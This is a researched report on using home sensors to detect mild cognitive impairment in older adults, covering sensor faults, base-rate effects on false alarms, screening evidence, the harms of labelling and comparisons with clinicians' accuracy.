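When a partner dies, movement in the home drops suddenly, and grief or loneliness may then change the survivor's habits for months. The 2023 study discarded all data recorded after a partner's death, which was sensible for research, but a system in daily use can't do the same. *Sensor-Based Assessment of Social Isolation and Loneliness in Older Adults* describes studies that look for loneliness in sleep, toilet use, kitchen activity, time in the living room and outings. Other teams use largely the same markers to detect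 MCI.

### Faults that look like behaviour

If the contact on the woman's front door stops working, she appears to have stopped going out. *A Systematic Survey on Sensor Failure Detection and Fault-Tolerance* reports that such faults are hard to catch because most detection methods were designed for sensors that report continuous values, such as thermometers. These methods do not suit motion detectors and door contacts, which report only when something happens.

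Faults are uncommon in any one device, but a home contains many devices. *The IDEAL household energy dataset* covers 255 British homes with 3,665 sensor boxes, built under the researchers' supervision. Batteries failed in 31 boxes, after an average of 233 days. In another 28, one reading stopped while the rest of the box kept working. These 59 failures could have affected up to 23% of the homes. The partial failures are more dangerous for a monitoring system because the box still appears to be working.

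Some sensor faults are also seasonal. In *Integrated Telehealth and Telecare for Monitoring Frail Elderly with Chronic Disease*, a few of the pressure sensors under mattresses and chair cushions reacted to room temperature and gave unreliable data. Such a sensor could falsely indicate a change in sleep every autumn when the heating comes on.

### The people whom studies leave out

A system in daily use would have to tell all these causes apart, but researchers often exclude people affected by them. Tan and colleagues left out anyone who needed a walking aid or had another neurological disease, which would include Parkinson's disease and the after-effects of a stroke. Petersen and colleagues required participants to be in average health for their age. SINEW, the Singapore project, also excludes people with psychiatric disorders or disabling frailty. These choices make it easier to isolate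 the effect of MCI, but they remove most of the people who might trigger a false alarm.

To test whether a system can distinguish MCI from depression, frailty, chronic pain or heart failure, researchers would need comparison groups of cognitively normal people with each of these conditions.

### An alert about change instead of a dementia label

One reply is that a marked change in an old person's behaviour deserves attention whatever its cause. This is a good argument for a general health alert, which reports a change and leaves a person to explain it. The Swiss system in *Acceptability Among Community Healthcare Nurses of Intelligent Wireless Sensor-system Technology* works this way. It compares movement, toilet visits, time in bed and use of the fridge with the previous two weeks and alerts a nurse if they differ by more than 20%.

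An alert that behaviour has changed needs less evidence than a dementia label, because a nurse can check it with a phone call or visit. A label of possible dementia might also lead the family to wait for a memory clinic appointment, when likely causes such as infection and heart failure need treatment within days.

The evidence that monitoring helps is encouraging but limited. *Effects of a mobility monitoring system on the cost of care* cites work in a Missouri retirement community where residents with sensors and automated health alerts were able to stay 1.7 years longer than residents without them. Nurses there coordinated the care, so the result may not apply to an isolated flat where nobody responds to the alerts. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* found that the benefits depended on good knowledge of the person's routines, and that the data sometimes raised new worries.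 Every alert also takes up somebody's time, and an alert meant to catch changes from any cause will go off more often.

*Real-Time Detection of Behavioral Anomalies of Older People Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned French trial that will test this kind of output more directly, by monitoring 25 people and asking them, their carers and support workers whether each alert was relevant. This is a suitable test for a general alert but not for a diagnosis, because an alert can be relevant even if the diagnosis is wrong.

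Even if any change in behaviour deserves attention, it does not follow that monitoring can detect dementia, and a short baseline may make detection harder. Suppose a person's outings fall by 1% a week. After a year they will have dropped by about 40%, but no fortnight will differ from the one before by more than about 2%, so the Swiss rule would never trigger an alert. Detecting the decline would require a baseline from months or years earlier, and over that time frailty, chronic pain, loneliness and ordinary ageing could all have produced the same change. For the woman in the example, the data justify at most a message that her outings have halved and her nights have become more disturbed since a given date. Her doctor could then ask about her mood, her hip and her tablets, and test her memory.

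## How often would a system be wrong, and who would be harmed?

A doctor who receives an alert about a patient needs to know how often such alerts are right, which depends on the base rate as well as on the system's accuracy. *Deep learning for early detection of mild cognitive impairment* gives the clearest recent figures for home sensors, a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 92%, in a study where 45% of the participants had MCI. Suppose that both figures hold for new people, which nobody has shown, and that a health service monitors 1,000 older people for a month.

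### One month, 1,000 people

If 10% of them have MCI, the system flags 77 of those 100 people and misses 23. It also flags 8% of the 900 people without MCI, which is 72 false alarms. Of the 149 flags, 77 are right, so the positive predictive value is 52%. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

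With these figures it gives 0.077 ÷ (0.077 + 0.072), or 0.52. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| Share with MCI | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right | People with MCI missed | Unflagged people without MCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44.5%, as in the study | 343 | 44 | 89% | 102 | 83% |
| 20% | 154 | 64 | 71% | 46 | 94% |
| 10% | 77 | 72 | 52% | 23 | 97% |
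| 6% | 46 | 75 | 38% | 14 | 98% |

Moon and colleagues estimate that 6–20% of people aged 60 to 89 have MCI, a range that covers the lower three rows. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020) gives a much wider range, 3–42% of people aged 65 or over, partly because researchers use different criteria for MCI. The share in the smart-home study is above both ranges.

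Because most people are healthy, specificity matters more than sensitivity. At a base rate of 10%, if a system found all 100 people with MCI but kept the same specificity, only 58% of its flags would be correct. Halving the false alarms instead would make 68% of flags correct. For four flags in five to be correct, specificity would have to be about 98%.

Lower accuracy in real use would worsen every figure in the table. If sensitivity were 65% and specificity 84%, the lower ends of the study's confidence intervals, 31% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 10% and 21% at a base rate of 6%. A model that had learned to recognise particular homes could be even less accurate.

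A flag raises the probability that a person has MCI from 10% to 52%. That could justify a memory test, but it is a poor basis for telling anyone that they have MCI.

A correct flag also does not mean that dementia will follow. The Task Force cites studies in which 10–40% of people with MCI returned to normal cognition over four to five years. If about a third developed dementia within five years, that would be about 26 of the 77 people, or one in six of everyone flagged. In the commentary *Mild cognitive impairment*, Isaacs (2023) estimates that about half have not progressed after five years, which would raise the figure to about one in four of everyone flagged.

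### Checking every month

The network in the smart-home study used 30 days of data, so a service could run it every month. If errors were independent from month to month, a healthy person would have a 37% chance (0.92¹²) of going a year without a false alarm, and 569 of the 900 healthy people would get at least one. The system would also flag nearly all of the 100 people with MCI at some point, but only 15% of the people flagged at least once would have MCI.

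In practice, the system's errors for the same person are correlated from month to month. A healthy person whose lifelong habits resemble those of the MCI group will probably get the same result in February as in January. In the extreme case, the system would flag the same 72 healthy people every month, and only 8% of healthy people would ever get a false alarm. The true share therefore lies between 8% and 63%.

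As an invented example of a case in the middle, suppose 5% of healthy people resemble the MCI group so closely that the system flags them every month, and each of the other healthy people has about a 3.2% chance of a false alarm in any month. The system still flags 8% of healthy people each month, but over a year about 35% get at least one false alarm.

A rule that requires flags in several consecutive months would prevent most of the alarms caused by one bad month. It would not help the 5% whom the system always flags, 45 people in this example. They and their doctors may mistake a sixth flag in a row for confirmation, because it comes from the same habits as the first and adds almost no evidence.

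NIHR ARC Greater Manchester, an English health research collaboration, reviewed a digital platform for tracking cognition and found no evidence on how screening people with it, perhaps repeatedly, affects their health.

### When no alert comes

If 10% of 1,000 people have MCI, the system leaves 851 people unflagged, and 828 of them do not have MCI, which gives a negative predictive value of 97%. A system that never flagged anyone would have a negative predictive value of 90% in the same group, and 97% if only 3% of people had MCI. A high figure can therefore mean little more than that the condition is uncommon. The number of people missed is more informative, and here the system would miss 23 of the 100 people with MCI.

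For someone with no symptoms, the absence of a flag lowers the chance of MCI from 10% to just under 3%, provided that the sensitivity holds up. It is less reliable for people who have already noticed memory trouble, who would most want reassurance, because they start from a higher chance of MCI. If 45% of them had MCI, as in the smart-home study, about one in six of those without a flag would have it.

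False reassurance could also delay a visit to the doctor. In *Psychosocial impact of being diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment*, Munawar, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) questioned 47 people diagnosed with the condition at a Dublin memory clinic. Only ten had been referred because of their own concerns, while a worried relative had prompted 16 of the referrals and a general practitioner 12. A daughter who knows that sensors have found no signs of decline in her father may put off taking him to a doctor about his repeated questions. How often this would happen is unknown.

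Such a delay would add to the years that usually pass between first symptoms and diagnosis. In the meantime, a person with undetected decline may make poor financial decisions or stop following a treatment plan, both of which the Task Force lists among the burdens of cognitive impairment. Doctors would have to assess a patient with symptoms in the usual way, whatever the sensor results.

### What an earlier diagnosis can offer

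Finding the other 77 people could benefit them. The Task Force notes that early detection can reveal reversible causes of impairment and help doctors anticipate that a patient will struggle with instructions. It also gives people time to plan their care and finances while they still can.

Drugs have strengthened the case for early detection. Regulators have approved antibodies that remove amyloid from the brain, such as lecanemab and donanemab, only for the earlier stages of Alzheimer's disease, so a late diagnosis can rule them out. The UK National Screening Committee's *Population screening for dementia in adults* (2025) cites an analysis of 19 studies with 15,275 patients, which found that such antibodies slowed the loss of cognition and daily function. However, brain swelling on scans was almost eight times as common as with placebo. Another analysis it cites, of ten trials, found that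 none of the three antibodies covered preserved cognition better than placebo. The reviewers concluded that drugs had yet to show meaningful benefits in early disease once safety and cost were taken into account. A sensor flag would be only a first step towards these drugs, because patients must have tests for amyloid before treatment.

The evidence for other kinds of help comes mostly from people whose dementia is already obvious without a sensor. The Task Force pooled nine trials of education and training for carers and found that carers' burden fell by an average of 2.5 points on an 88-point scale. Most of these carers were looking after people with moderate dementia. In four trials, the older dementia drugs donepezil or memantine did not improve overall cognition in people with MCI. The UK reviewers looked for treatment studies in people whose MCI had been detected by a population screening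 programme and found none.

Nearly four in five Americans would want to know that they had Alzheimer's disease before the symptoms became disruptive, according to a letter to Congress published by the National Consumers League (2026). The letter is advocacy, asking Congress to let Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pay for blood tests. The figure also doesn't show that people would want a flag that may be wrong half the time.

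Routine check-ups may already bring some diagnoses forward. The Sealy Center on Aging's *Annual wellness visits, cognitive function, and early dementia diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which older Americans who had a yearly Medicare wellness visit were more likely to have mild cognitive impairment identified sooner. People who attend check-ups may differ from those who don't, and an earlier diagnosis does not by itself show that anyone was better off.

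### What happened when clinics screened for dementia

The direct evidence on benefit and harm comes from trials of brief memory tests in doctors' surgeries, not from home sensors. The main trial, IU CHOICE, randomly assigned 4,005 patients aged 65 or over in Indiana to screening or no screening. Those who screened positive could have a full diagnostic assessment. Its protocol, *The Indiana University Cognitive Health Outcomes Investigation of the Comparative Effectiveness*, listed finding reversible causes, earlier treatment and better planning among the hoped-for benefits, and depression, anxiety and labelling among the possible harms.

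In the trial, depression and anxiety were no more common in the screened group at one, six or twelve months, and quality of life did not differ. After a year, the two groups had used health care and planned for future care to a similar extent.

This is reassuring about offering a test, but less so about testing positive. Most of the screened patients tested negative, so the group's average would have diluted any distress among the rest. If one in ten screened positive and each scored 1.5 points higher for depression on the trial's 27-point scale, the group's average would rise by 0.15 points, which is less than the trial's margin of error of about 0.19.

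The researchers were also missing 42% of the quality-of-life data at 12 months, and 66% of the patients who screened positive refused the diagnostic assessment. If people flagged by home sensors refused at the same rate, only about 51 of the 149 would be assessed. About 26 of the 77 people with MCI would have it confirmed, and about 48 of the 72 people without it would never learn that the alarm was false.

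The IU School of Medicine's *Study sheds new light on impact of Alzheimer's screening for caregivers* (2026) reports on a newer trial of 1,808 pairs of patients and family members at 29 Indiana clinics. Over two years, screening did not worsen the relatives' quality of life, depression or anxiety, but it also did not leave them better prepared for caring. Nicole Fowler, who led the trial, thinks that early diagnosis may help families when it leads to assessment, treatment and continuing support, but that offering a test is not enough. An alert from a sensor system would presumably not be enough either if nobody followed it up.

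### What the screening committees recommend

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force concluded in 2020 that the evidence was insufficient to weigh the benefits of screening older adults for cognitive impairment against the harms. It stresses that this is not a recommendation for or against screening. Its *Final Research Plan* (2025) is part of an unfinished update.

The UK National Screening Committee goes further and recommends against screening the adult population. It restated this position in November 2025, and *Minutes published of UK NSC November 2025 meeting* (2026) attributes it to the lack of an accurate and reliable test and the limited treatments.

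Much of the concern about accuracy comes from the base rate, the share of people tested who have dementia. In 14 studies pooled by the Task Force, the Mini-Mental State Examination had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 90% for dementia. The Task Force also estimates that 3.2% of Americans aged 65 to 74 have dementia, 9.9% of those aged 75 to 84 and 29.3% of those aged 85 or over. With these figures, about 23% of positive results would be correct in the youngest group, 49% in the middle group and 79% in the oldest. The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence Map on Population Screening for Dementia* (2025) likewise reports that most people under 85 who screen positive on cognitive tests do not have dementia. Home sensors would have to detect MCI, which is harder, and would do so with lower sensitivity.

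When the UK committee consulted the public before its decision, the Alzheimer's Society, Alzheimer's Research UK and Dementia UK supported the recommendation but wanted a brief review of the evidence every year instead of every three years. A consultant in old age psychiatry warned that screening would burden services that were "already overwhelmed". A geriatrician agreed that the evidence for screening everyone was limited but argued for testing people over 65 who come into contact with medical services, and anyone who has had delirium.

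Both positions concern people without recognised symptoms. A company that sold dementia monitoring to the general public would in effect be offering the kind of screening that neither committee recommends. A doctor who used sensor data to help assess a patient already worried about their memory would not be screening in this sense.

### Living with a label

The Task Force cites some studies linking awareness of a diagnosis of cognitive impairment to more stress and depression and a lower quality of life, and others that found no such link. It describes the evidence on false positives as limited.

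In Dublin, 28 of the 47 patients said that the diagnosis had not affected their mood or self-esteem, and 16 mainly felt relieved that they did not have dementia. Six were shocked and one felt stigmatised. Ten had scores suggesting an anxiety disorder, but Munawar and colleagues had no earlier scores to compare them with.

The patients may have been calm because they had not taken the diagnosis in. Most did not recall being told they had MCI, and only eight thought their problems might get worse or were likely to. Isaacs argues that the study does not rule out significant harm, especially if doctors described the risk of dementia more memorably. A family would be unlikely to forget a phone alert headed "possible early dementia".

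*The relationship between perceived stigma and perceived stress in cognitive decline* suggests that the common view of MCI as a first stage of dementia may cause stress. *Improving Early Dementia Detection Among Diverse Older Adults With Cognitive Concerns*, the protocol for a later screening trial, cites the reassuring results from Indiana but describes the risk of stigma as "not known". One general practitioner who responded to the UK consultation cited a review in which fear of the diagnosis, stigma and distress made people hesitant to be screened.

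The practical effects in Dublin were small. One person gave up driving and three drove more cautiously, while 27 carried on as before. Two retired early, one changed post and one cut their working hours. After the diagnosis, five made a will and five set up an enduring power of attorney, which lets a chosen person take decisions for them later. These steps are sensible for someone who has MCI, but a healthy person who stopped driving because of a false alarm would lose independence needlessly.

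Someone applying for travel or long-term care insurance might have to disclose an alert even if no doctor had confirmed it, depending on the country and the policy's wording. Munawar and colleagues report nothing on insurance.

Family relationships can change too. In the Dublin study, 16 of the 36 relatives and friends took over some of the patient's responsibilities around the time of the diagnosis, most often financial planning, but also cooking, driving and medication. If a false alarm prompted a son to start cooking and shopping for his mother, she would use the stove less and go out less. The sensors would record both changes, and the system could classify them as further decline.

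Medical follow-up can also appear to confirm a false alarm. Isaacs reports that more than 40% of cognitively healthy people aged 80 or over test positive for amyloid. If all 72 people with false alarms were in that age group and took the test, about 29 would test positive. A full cognitive assessment before any amyloid test would avoid most of these errors.

### How monitored people see the sensors

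*I had eyes on me to help me* (Oh, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) analysed interviews with 30 people with MCI in Philadelphia who lived alone and had had a depth sensor in the living room for a year. Most were comfortable with it. The sensor measured how they walked to predict their risk of falling, not to detect dementia, and nobody received a label from it. The researchers could interview only people who had agreed to the sensor and kept it for the year, so those most troubled by monitoring are probably missing.

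Some participants felt that somebody was watching over them. One described the device as a "security blanket", and another said it was good to feel that someone would know if she fell. A third doubted that anyone was monitoring it around the clock. This sense of protection is a benefit in itself, but people whose homes contain sensors for memory problems might wrongly assume that somebody would notice if their memory failed.

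Monitoring also changed how some people behaved. Several avoided undressing in front of the sensor, and some wore thick coats indoors. One woman walked more carefully because she did not want others to see her fall. This may have made her safer, but the sensor was not recording her usual walk.

False fall alerts did not seem to do much harm. One woman's grandson set off several by jumping in front of the sensor, partly to see whether the team would call her again. A fall alert is easy to disprove, since the person can answer the phone and say they are fine. Someone who receives a false alert about their memory cannot disprove it that way, and may start to see ordinary lapses as symptoms. The Task Force reports that between half and three-quarters of adults already have at least minor concerns about their memory.

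Most participants were willing to share their data with doctors and family, but eight said they needed someone to explain the dashboard before it was useful to them. Six could not tell whether the data were accurate, because they had never paid attention to how they walked or could not interpret the display. A flag for possible MCI would be harder to explain. At a base rate of 10%, the person explaining it would have to say that the flag was about as likely to be wrong as right, and that only an assessment could determine whether the participant had MCI.

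## How do these systems compare with a clinician's judgement?

When a home-monitoring system flags someone, a clinician assesses them, and that assessment is used to judge whether the flag was right. But clinicians also make mistakes, so some apparent false alarms may be correct. This makes it hard to tell whether a system is better or worse than a clinician, and researchers do not appear to have compared the two on the same patients.

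### Scoring a system against an imperfect diagnosis

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have MCI and that a system flags exactly those 100. Suppose also that clinicians are right about 85% of people, whether or not they have MCI. The clinicians diagnose 85 of the 100 and wrongly diagnose 135 of the other 900. Researchers who treat these 220 diagnoses as correct will report an accuracy of 85%, because the system agrees with the clinicians about 850 people. They will also report a sensitivity of only 39%, because the system flagged 85 of the 220, and they will count its other 15 flags as false alarms.

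The distortion can also favour a system. If clinicians misdiagnose 15% of people, a system that repeats all their mistakes and adds its own for another 5% will appear 95% accurate when it is right about only 80%. This is a risk for a model trained on clinicians' diagnoses, because training rewards it for reproducing them. Scoring a system against those diagnoses cannot show that it is more accurate than the clinicians.

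Researchers can use a stronger reference than one clinician's diagnosis, but each alternative has its own limits.

| Reference | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of experts | Whether specialists agree on the diagnosis | Whether they share a mistake |
| Follow-up over years | Whether the decline continued | How impaired the person was at the start |
| Biomarkers | Whether the brain has Alzheimer's changes | Whether those changes cause the symptoms |
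| Post-mortem examination | Which diseases affected the brain | How the person was managing years earlier |

Post-mortem findings don't reliably indicate a person's symptoms. Knopman (2020) notes that many people whose brains meet the criteria for Alzheimer's disease had no symptoms, or had symptoms other than the typical memory loss. Biomarkers have the same weakness. MCI is defined by cognitive test results and daily function, so neither a blood test nor an autopsy can confirm it. The best reference for a home system that detects MCI is probably a diagnosis by an expert panel that has not seen the sensor data, followed by repeat assessments over several years.

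### How often general practitioners recognise dementia

Clinicians' accuracy differs between detecting dementia and identifying its cause. *Clinical judgment of GPs for the diagnosis of dementia* (Creavin, Haworth and colleagues, 2021) examines detection in 240 people aged 70 or over who had cognitive symptoms. General practitioners (GPs) around Bristol recorded their "gut feeling" about each patient during a consultation. A specialist who did not know the GP's opinion assessed the patient for about an hour, typically seven weeks later.

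| General practitioner's impression | Specialist found dementia | Specialist found milder impairment | Specialist found normal cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 74 | 11 | 1 |
| Milder impairment | 52 | 41 | 27 |
| Normal cognition | 6 | 9 | 19 |

The general practitioners identified 74 of the 132 people with dementia, a sensitivity of 56%, with a specificity of 89%. Of the 58 people they missed, they judged 52 to have a milder impairment and six to be normal. They usually noticed that something was wrong but often misjudged how serious it was. For detecting any impairment, their sensitivity was 92% and their specificity only 40%.

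Pooled results are similar for dementia. A 2022 review from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined eight studies and found that clinicians' judgement had a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 89%. For any cognitive impairment, four studies gave a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 73%, with wide margins of error. An earlier meta-analysis, Mitchell, Meader and Pentzek's *Clinical recognition of dementia and cognitive impairment in primary care*, found that general practitioners recognised 73% of people with dementia but only 45% of those with MCI. They had recorded MCI in the notes of 11% of people who had it. A study that takes its diagnoses from medical records would therefore count many people with MCI as healthy.

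### How often specialists identify the right cause

Autopsies can test whether Alzheimer's disease was the cause of a person's dementia. *Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer Disease* (Beach, Monsell and colleagues, 2012) compared diagnoses made at specialist US centres with the autopsies of 919 people who had dementia. Sensitivity for Alzheimer's disease ranged from 71% to 87% and specificity from 44% to 71%, depending on how sure the clinicians had to be and how much brain damage the pathologists required to confirm the disease.

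The team's slides, *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, describe the errors. Of the 526 people clinicians had diagnosed with "probable" Alzheimer's disease, 88 (17%) had less than the minimum level of Alzheimer's changes, and many of these had other brain diseases, such as frontotemporal or Lewy body disease. Of the 271 people in whom clinicians had ruled out Alzheimer's as the cause, 107 had enough changes to meet the criteria.

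These patients were close to death, and diagnosis is harder in the early stages that home monitoring is meant to detect. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* examined 1,262 people at their first visit with a score of 0.5 on the Clinical Dementia Rating, the score that defined MCI in much of the Oregon research. The clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 56%.

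Those figures are somewhat harsh, because a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease counts as wrong if the person had both Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease. If anyone with Alzheimer's changes counts as having the disease, and a diagnosis of both diseases counts as a diagnosis of Alzheimer's, the figures are 61% and 69%. Some people may also have developed the changes after the visit. Even so, a specialist's opinion about the cause is a weak reference standard at this stage.

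Results outside the US vary. In a Brazilian study of 287 people with dementia, *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil*, the clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease had 83% sensitivity and 47% specificity. Pathologists classed the brains of some people with this diagnosis as normal. *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases*, based on 455 German autopsies, found good accuracy for Alzheimer's disease (AUC between 0.8 and 0.9) but much lower accuracy for some rarer diseases. Lewy body disease is often mistaken for Alzheimer's. *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia* reports that clinicians had recognised only 41% of 1,020 cases found at autopsy.

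Doctors can also be compared with a biological test while the patients are alive. Palmqvist, Tideman and colleagues (2024), in *Blood Biomarkers to Detect Alzheimer Disease in Primary Care and Secondary Care*, studied 1,213 Swedish patients with cognitive symptoms. After an examination, cognitive testing and a brain scan, primary care doctors correctly judged whether a patient had symptomatic Alzheimer's disease 61% of the time, and dementia specialists 73%. The blood test was right 91% of the time in both settings. About half of the patients had Alzheimer's changes, so the primary care doctors did only slightly better than guessing.

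The blood test had an advantage because it measures the same proteins as the spinal fluid test that determined who had those changes. But the study's design is a good model for home monitoring studies, because the doctors and the test assessed the same patients and the researchers had fixed the test's cut-offs beforehand in a different group. The doctors' low scores do not mean sensors would do better, because no home sensor measures amyloid or tau.

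### When a diagnosis of MCI does not last

Some people diagnosed with MCI also return to normal cognition. *Longitudinal Patterns and Predictors of Cognitive Impairment Classification Stability* reports that about 25–30% do so in community studies and 8–14% in clinic studies. In the Japanese town of Hisayama, 31% did so within five years (*Short-term and long-term reversion rates to normal cognition and their contributing factors*). In a Sydney study, 66 of 223 people with MCI had normal cognition two years later (*Factors Predicting Reversion from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Normal Cognitive Functioning*). The 223 excludes 11 people who had progressed to dementia.

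Some of these people had probably been tired or depressed when they took the tests, and others may have recovered. Chance also matters when a diagnosis depends on a cut-off. The trial in *Computerised cognitive training combined with nutritional counseling in mild cognitive impairment* admitted only people who scored 24 or less out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a brief test of memory, attention and other abilities. Six months later, 55% scored above 24, with no significant difference between the four combinations of training and dietary advice. Every group received some training, so we can't tell from this trial how many would have improved without it. But researchers should expect some improvement whenever they select people for a low score and test them again.

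Returning to normal cognition does not prove that a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment (MCI) was wrong. *The Clinical Course of Early and Late Mild Cognitive Impairment* found that people who recovered from late MCI, the more advanced form, were more likely to develop it again than people with normal cognition were to develop it for the first time. People who had recovered from early MCI fared no worse than those who had never had it.

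Unstable diagnoses make unreliable training labels. The October 2025 smart-home study had 61 people with MCI. If 30% of them returned to normal within a few years, the researchers could not know which of those roughly 18 people had been impaired when the sensors recorded their behaviour. Subagdja and colleagues, in Singapore, labelled behaviour by the nearest annual assessment, which can also produce conflicting labels. If someone's diagnosis changes from MCI to normal between two assessments but their habits stay the same, the model will learn that the same behaviour indicates both.

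### What comparisons exist

The smart-home network had a sensitivity of 77% for MCI, compared with 45% for general practitioners in the meta-analysis by Mitchell and colleagues. Its specificity of 92% was within the doctors' range of 87–95%. This comparison may overstate the network's advantage, because the doctors were judging their patients in routine practice and the network's figures may not hold for new people.

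The best available substitute for a direct comparison is to compare sensors with brief cognitive tests. Matias and colleagues describe these tests as often ineffective at detecting subtle departures from normal ageing, and proponents of passive monitoring commonly argue that it would detect what the tests miss. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) does miss a lot of mild impairment. Moon and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 97.5% for dementia with a Singapore version, but only 61%, presumably for milder impairment, with a cut-off of 26. They also cite an AUC of 0.77 for the MoCA in detecting mild neurocognitive disorder, which is close to MCI. Published AUCs for home sensors range from about 0.6 to 0.97, so they could be used to argue that sensors are either better or worse than brief tests.

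To test whether sensors detect the cases the MMSE misses, researchers would need people who score well on the MMSE but have MCI according to a full assessment. Rawtaer and colleagues came close in their Singapore feasibility study, because their definition of MCI included an MMSE score of 24 to 27, above the traditional cut-off for dementia. They found no significant group differences on the sensor measures and no significant correlation between those measures and the psychological tests.

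The average MoCA score, by contrast, was 24.0 in people with MCI and 27.5 in the others, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations, compared with a quarter of a standard deviation for daily steps. The comparison favoured the MoCA, which had helped to decide who was in which group. The study was also small, and it examined the sensor measures one at a time, so a model that combined them might do better. But the study does not support the claim that sensors detect what the MMSE misses. Another pilot study, *Assessing the cognitive decline of people in the spectrum of AD*, timed everyday tasks in a smart home. People with MCI tended to take longer, but the groups overlapped too much for the researchers to compare them further.

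*The use of the integrated cognitive assessment* has a more direct design, comparing a computerised cognitive test and the MoCA with memory-clinic diagnoses. The MoCA missed two of the three people with MCI and the computerised test missed one. However, two of the three people with dementia could not complete the computerised test. With only 12 participants, the study cannot show which test is better, but it shows that a comparison has to count people for whom a tool gives no result. In a home-monitoring study, these would include people who unplug the bed mat or stop charging the watch.

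### What doctors and sensors can each contribute

Doctors can ask a relative what happened before the sensors were installed, and the answer is informative. In the Sydney study, MCI was less likely to disappear if someone close to the person had also noticed memory problems.

Sensors record what happens between appointments. Civitarese and Bettini cite evidence that subtle changes in daily activities can appear up to ten years before a diagnosis of dementia. Clinicians reassessed the Milan patients every six months, and a bed mat could record about 180 nights in that time. Doctors could use these records to check whether a problem the patient mentions is new, how often it happens and whether it has lasted.

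The Milan results show why sensor data and a doctor's assessment should be used together. Changes in how long and how continuously people slept were larger in patients whose MCI did not come from a neurodegenerative disease. Civitarese and Bettini suggest that anxiety and depression may have made these patients' sleep more easily disturbed. Sensors can record disturbed sleep, but a doctor has to ask the patient about anxiety or depression to find out whether they might be contributing to it.

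Sensors might also help predict whose MCI will last. In Hisayama, people with MCI who had no difficulty with activities such as shopping and managing money were more likely to return to normal cognition. Home sensors record some related activities, such as cooking, but nobody seems to have tested whether they can predict recovery.

### How alerts affect clinicians

Clinicians who receive too many unhelpful alerts may start to ignore them, a problem called alert fatigue. In *Acceptability Among Community Healthcare Nurses of Intelligent Wireless Sensor-system Technology*, 17 Swiss nurses judged 608 alerts from home sensors. They found 55% irrelevant and 22.5% directly useful, while another 15.5% needed a phone call or visit to clarify. The remaining 7% were technical errors. *Understanding Smart Home Sensor Data for Ageing in Place* describes a three-month British pilot in which 46 of 61 alerts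 were false. Participants accepted a few false alarms, but repeated ones made them trust the system less.

Careful design reduces the number of alerts but doesn't solve the problem. *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* (Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports on a system that monitored 48 low-income older people in the US, most of them for six months. The system merged some overlapping alerts and suppressed repeats of the same type within a week. It still produced 4,719 alerts, about 16 per home each month. Health workers and nurses responded to 78% of them and contacted participants 1,060 times, which led to 72 interventions, or one for every 66 alerts. At that rate, a practice monitoring 200 patients would receive about 3,300 alerts a month.

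These systems monitored general health, and a monthly flag for MCI would be much rarer than their flags. But ignored flags reduce the benefit of any system. If a system flags 77% of people with MCI and doctors follow up 60% of its flags, only 46% of people with MCI get an assessment because of it.

Clinicians can also trust an alert too much. In the example of 1,000 older people, the system flags 149, of whom 77 have MCI. If general practitioners assessed all 149 with the accuracy that Cochrane found for any cognitive impairment, and their mistakes were unrelated to the system's, they would agree with about 65 of the correct flags and 19 of the false ones. Of the people they judged impaired, 77% would have MCI, compared with 52% if they simply accepted every flag. This improvement depends on doctors making an independent judgement, which is harder after reading an alert for "possible MCI".

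There seems to be no direct evidence on how often clinicians defer to home-sensor alerts. But experts can easily find a medical reason for a pattern they have already seen, as the Milan researchers did. A doctor who reads a fluent summary of a patient's changed routine could just as easily interpret the changes as signs of the suggested diagnosis.

Over-trust can also distort research. If the clinicians who make the reference diagnosis have seen the alerts, some will be swayed towards agreeing with them, and the system will appear more accurate than it is.

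### Testing the clinician with and without the system

Since a doctor would interpret any alert, a fair test compares the same clinicians' judgements with and without the system. Each clinician first records a judgement from the usual assessment, then sees the sensor data and records a second one. Experts who have seen neither the sensor data nor those judgements decide who has mild cognitive impairment (MCI).

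Suppose a clinician assesses 200 patients and is right about 140. After seeing the sensor data, the clinician changes 30 judgements, 20 from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, so accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. If the data were useless and each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time. A study would therefore need more than 200 patients to show convincingly that a gain of this size was real.

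How clinicians combine the information also matters. Creavin, Fish and colleagues (2023), in *A diagnostic test accuracy study investigating GP clinical impression*, gave brief tests to the same 240 Bristol patients. For dementia, the MoCA had a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of only 16%. When both the doctor and the MoCA had to indicate dementia for a patient to count as positive, sensitivity was 55% and specificity 87%, almost the same as for the doctor alone. The MoCA flagged so many people that a positive MoCA added almost nothing to the doctor's judgement. A home system with many false alarms could have the same problem.

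Creavin and colleagues found it more efficient to choose the next test based on the doctor's impression. They recommended a questionnaire for a relative if the doctor suspected dementia, and a six-question test that typically took one minute if the doctor did not.

*Blood biomarkers to improve dementia diagnostic accuracy* tested what blood markers add to a model based on the MMSE and routine clinical information, such as a patient's difficulties with daily life. Home-sensor researchers could likewise test what their markers add to a model that already includes a brief cognitive test and a relative's answers.

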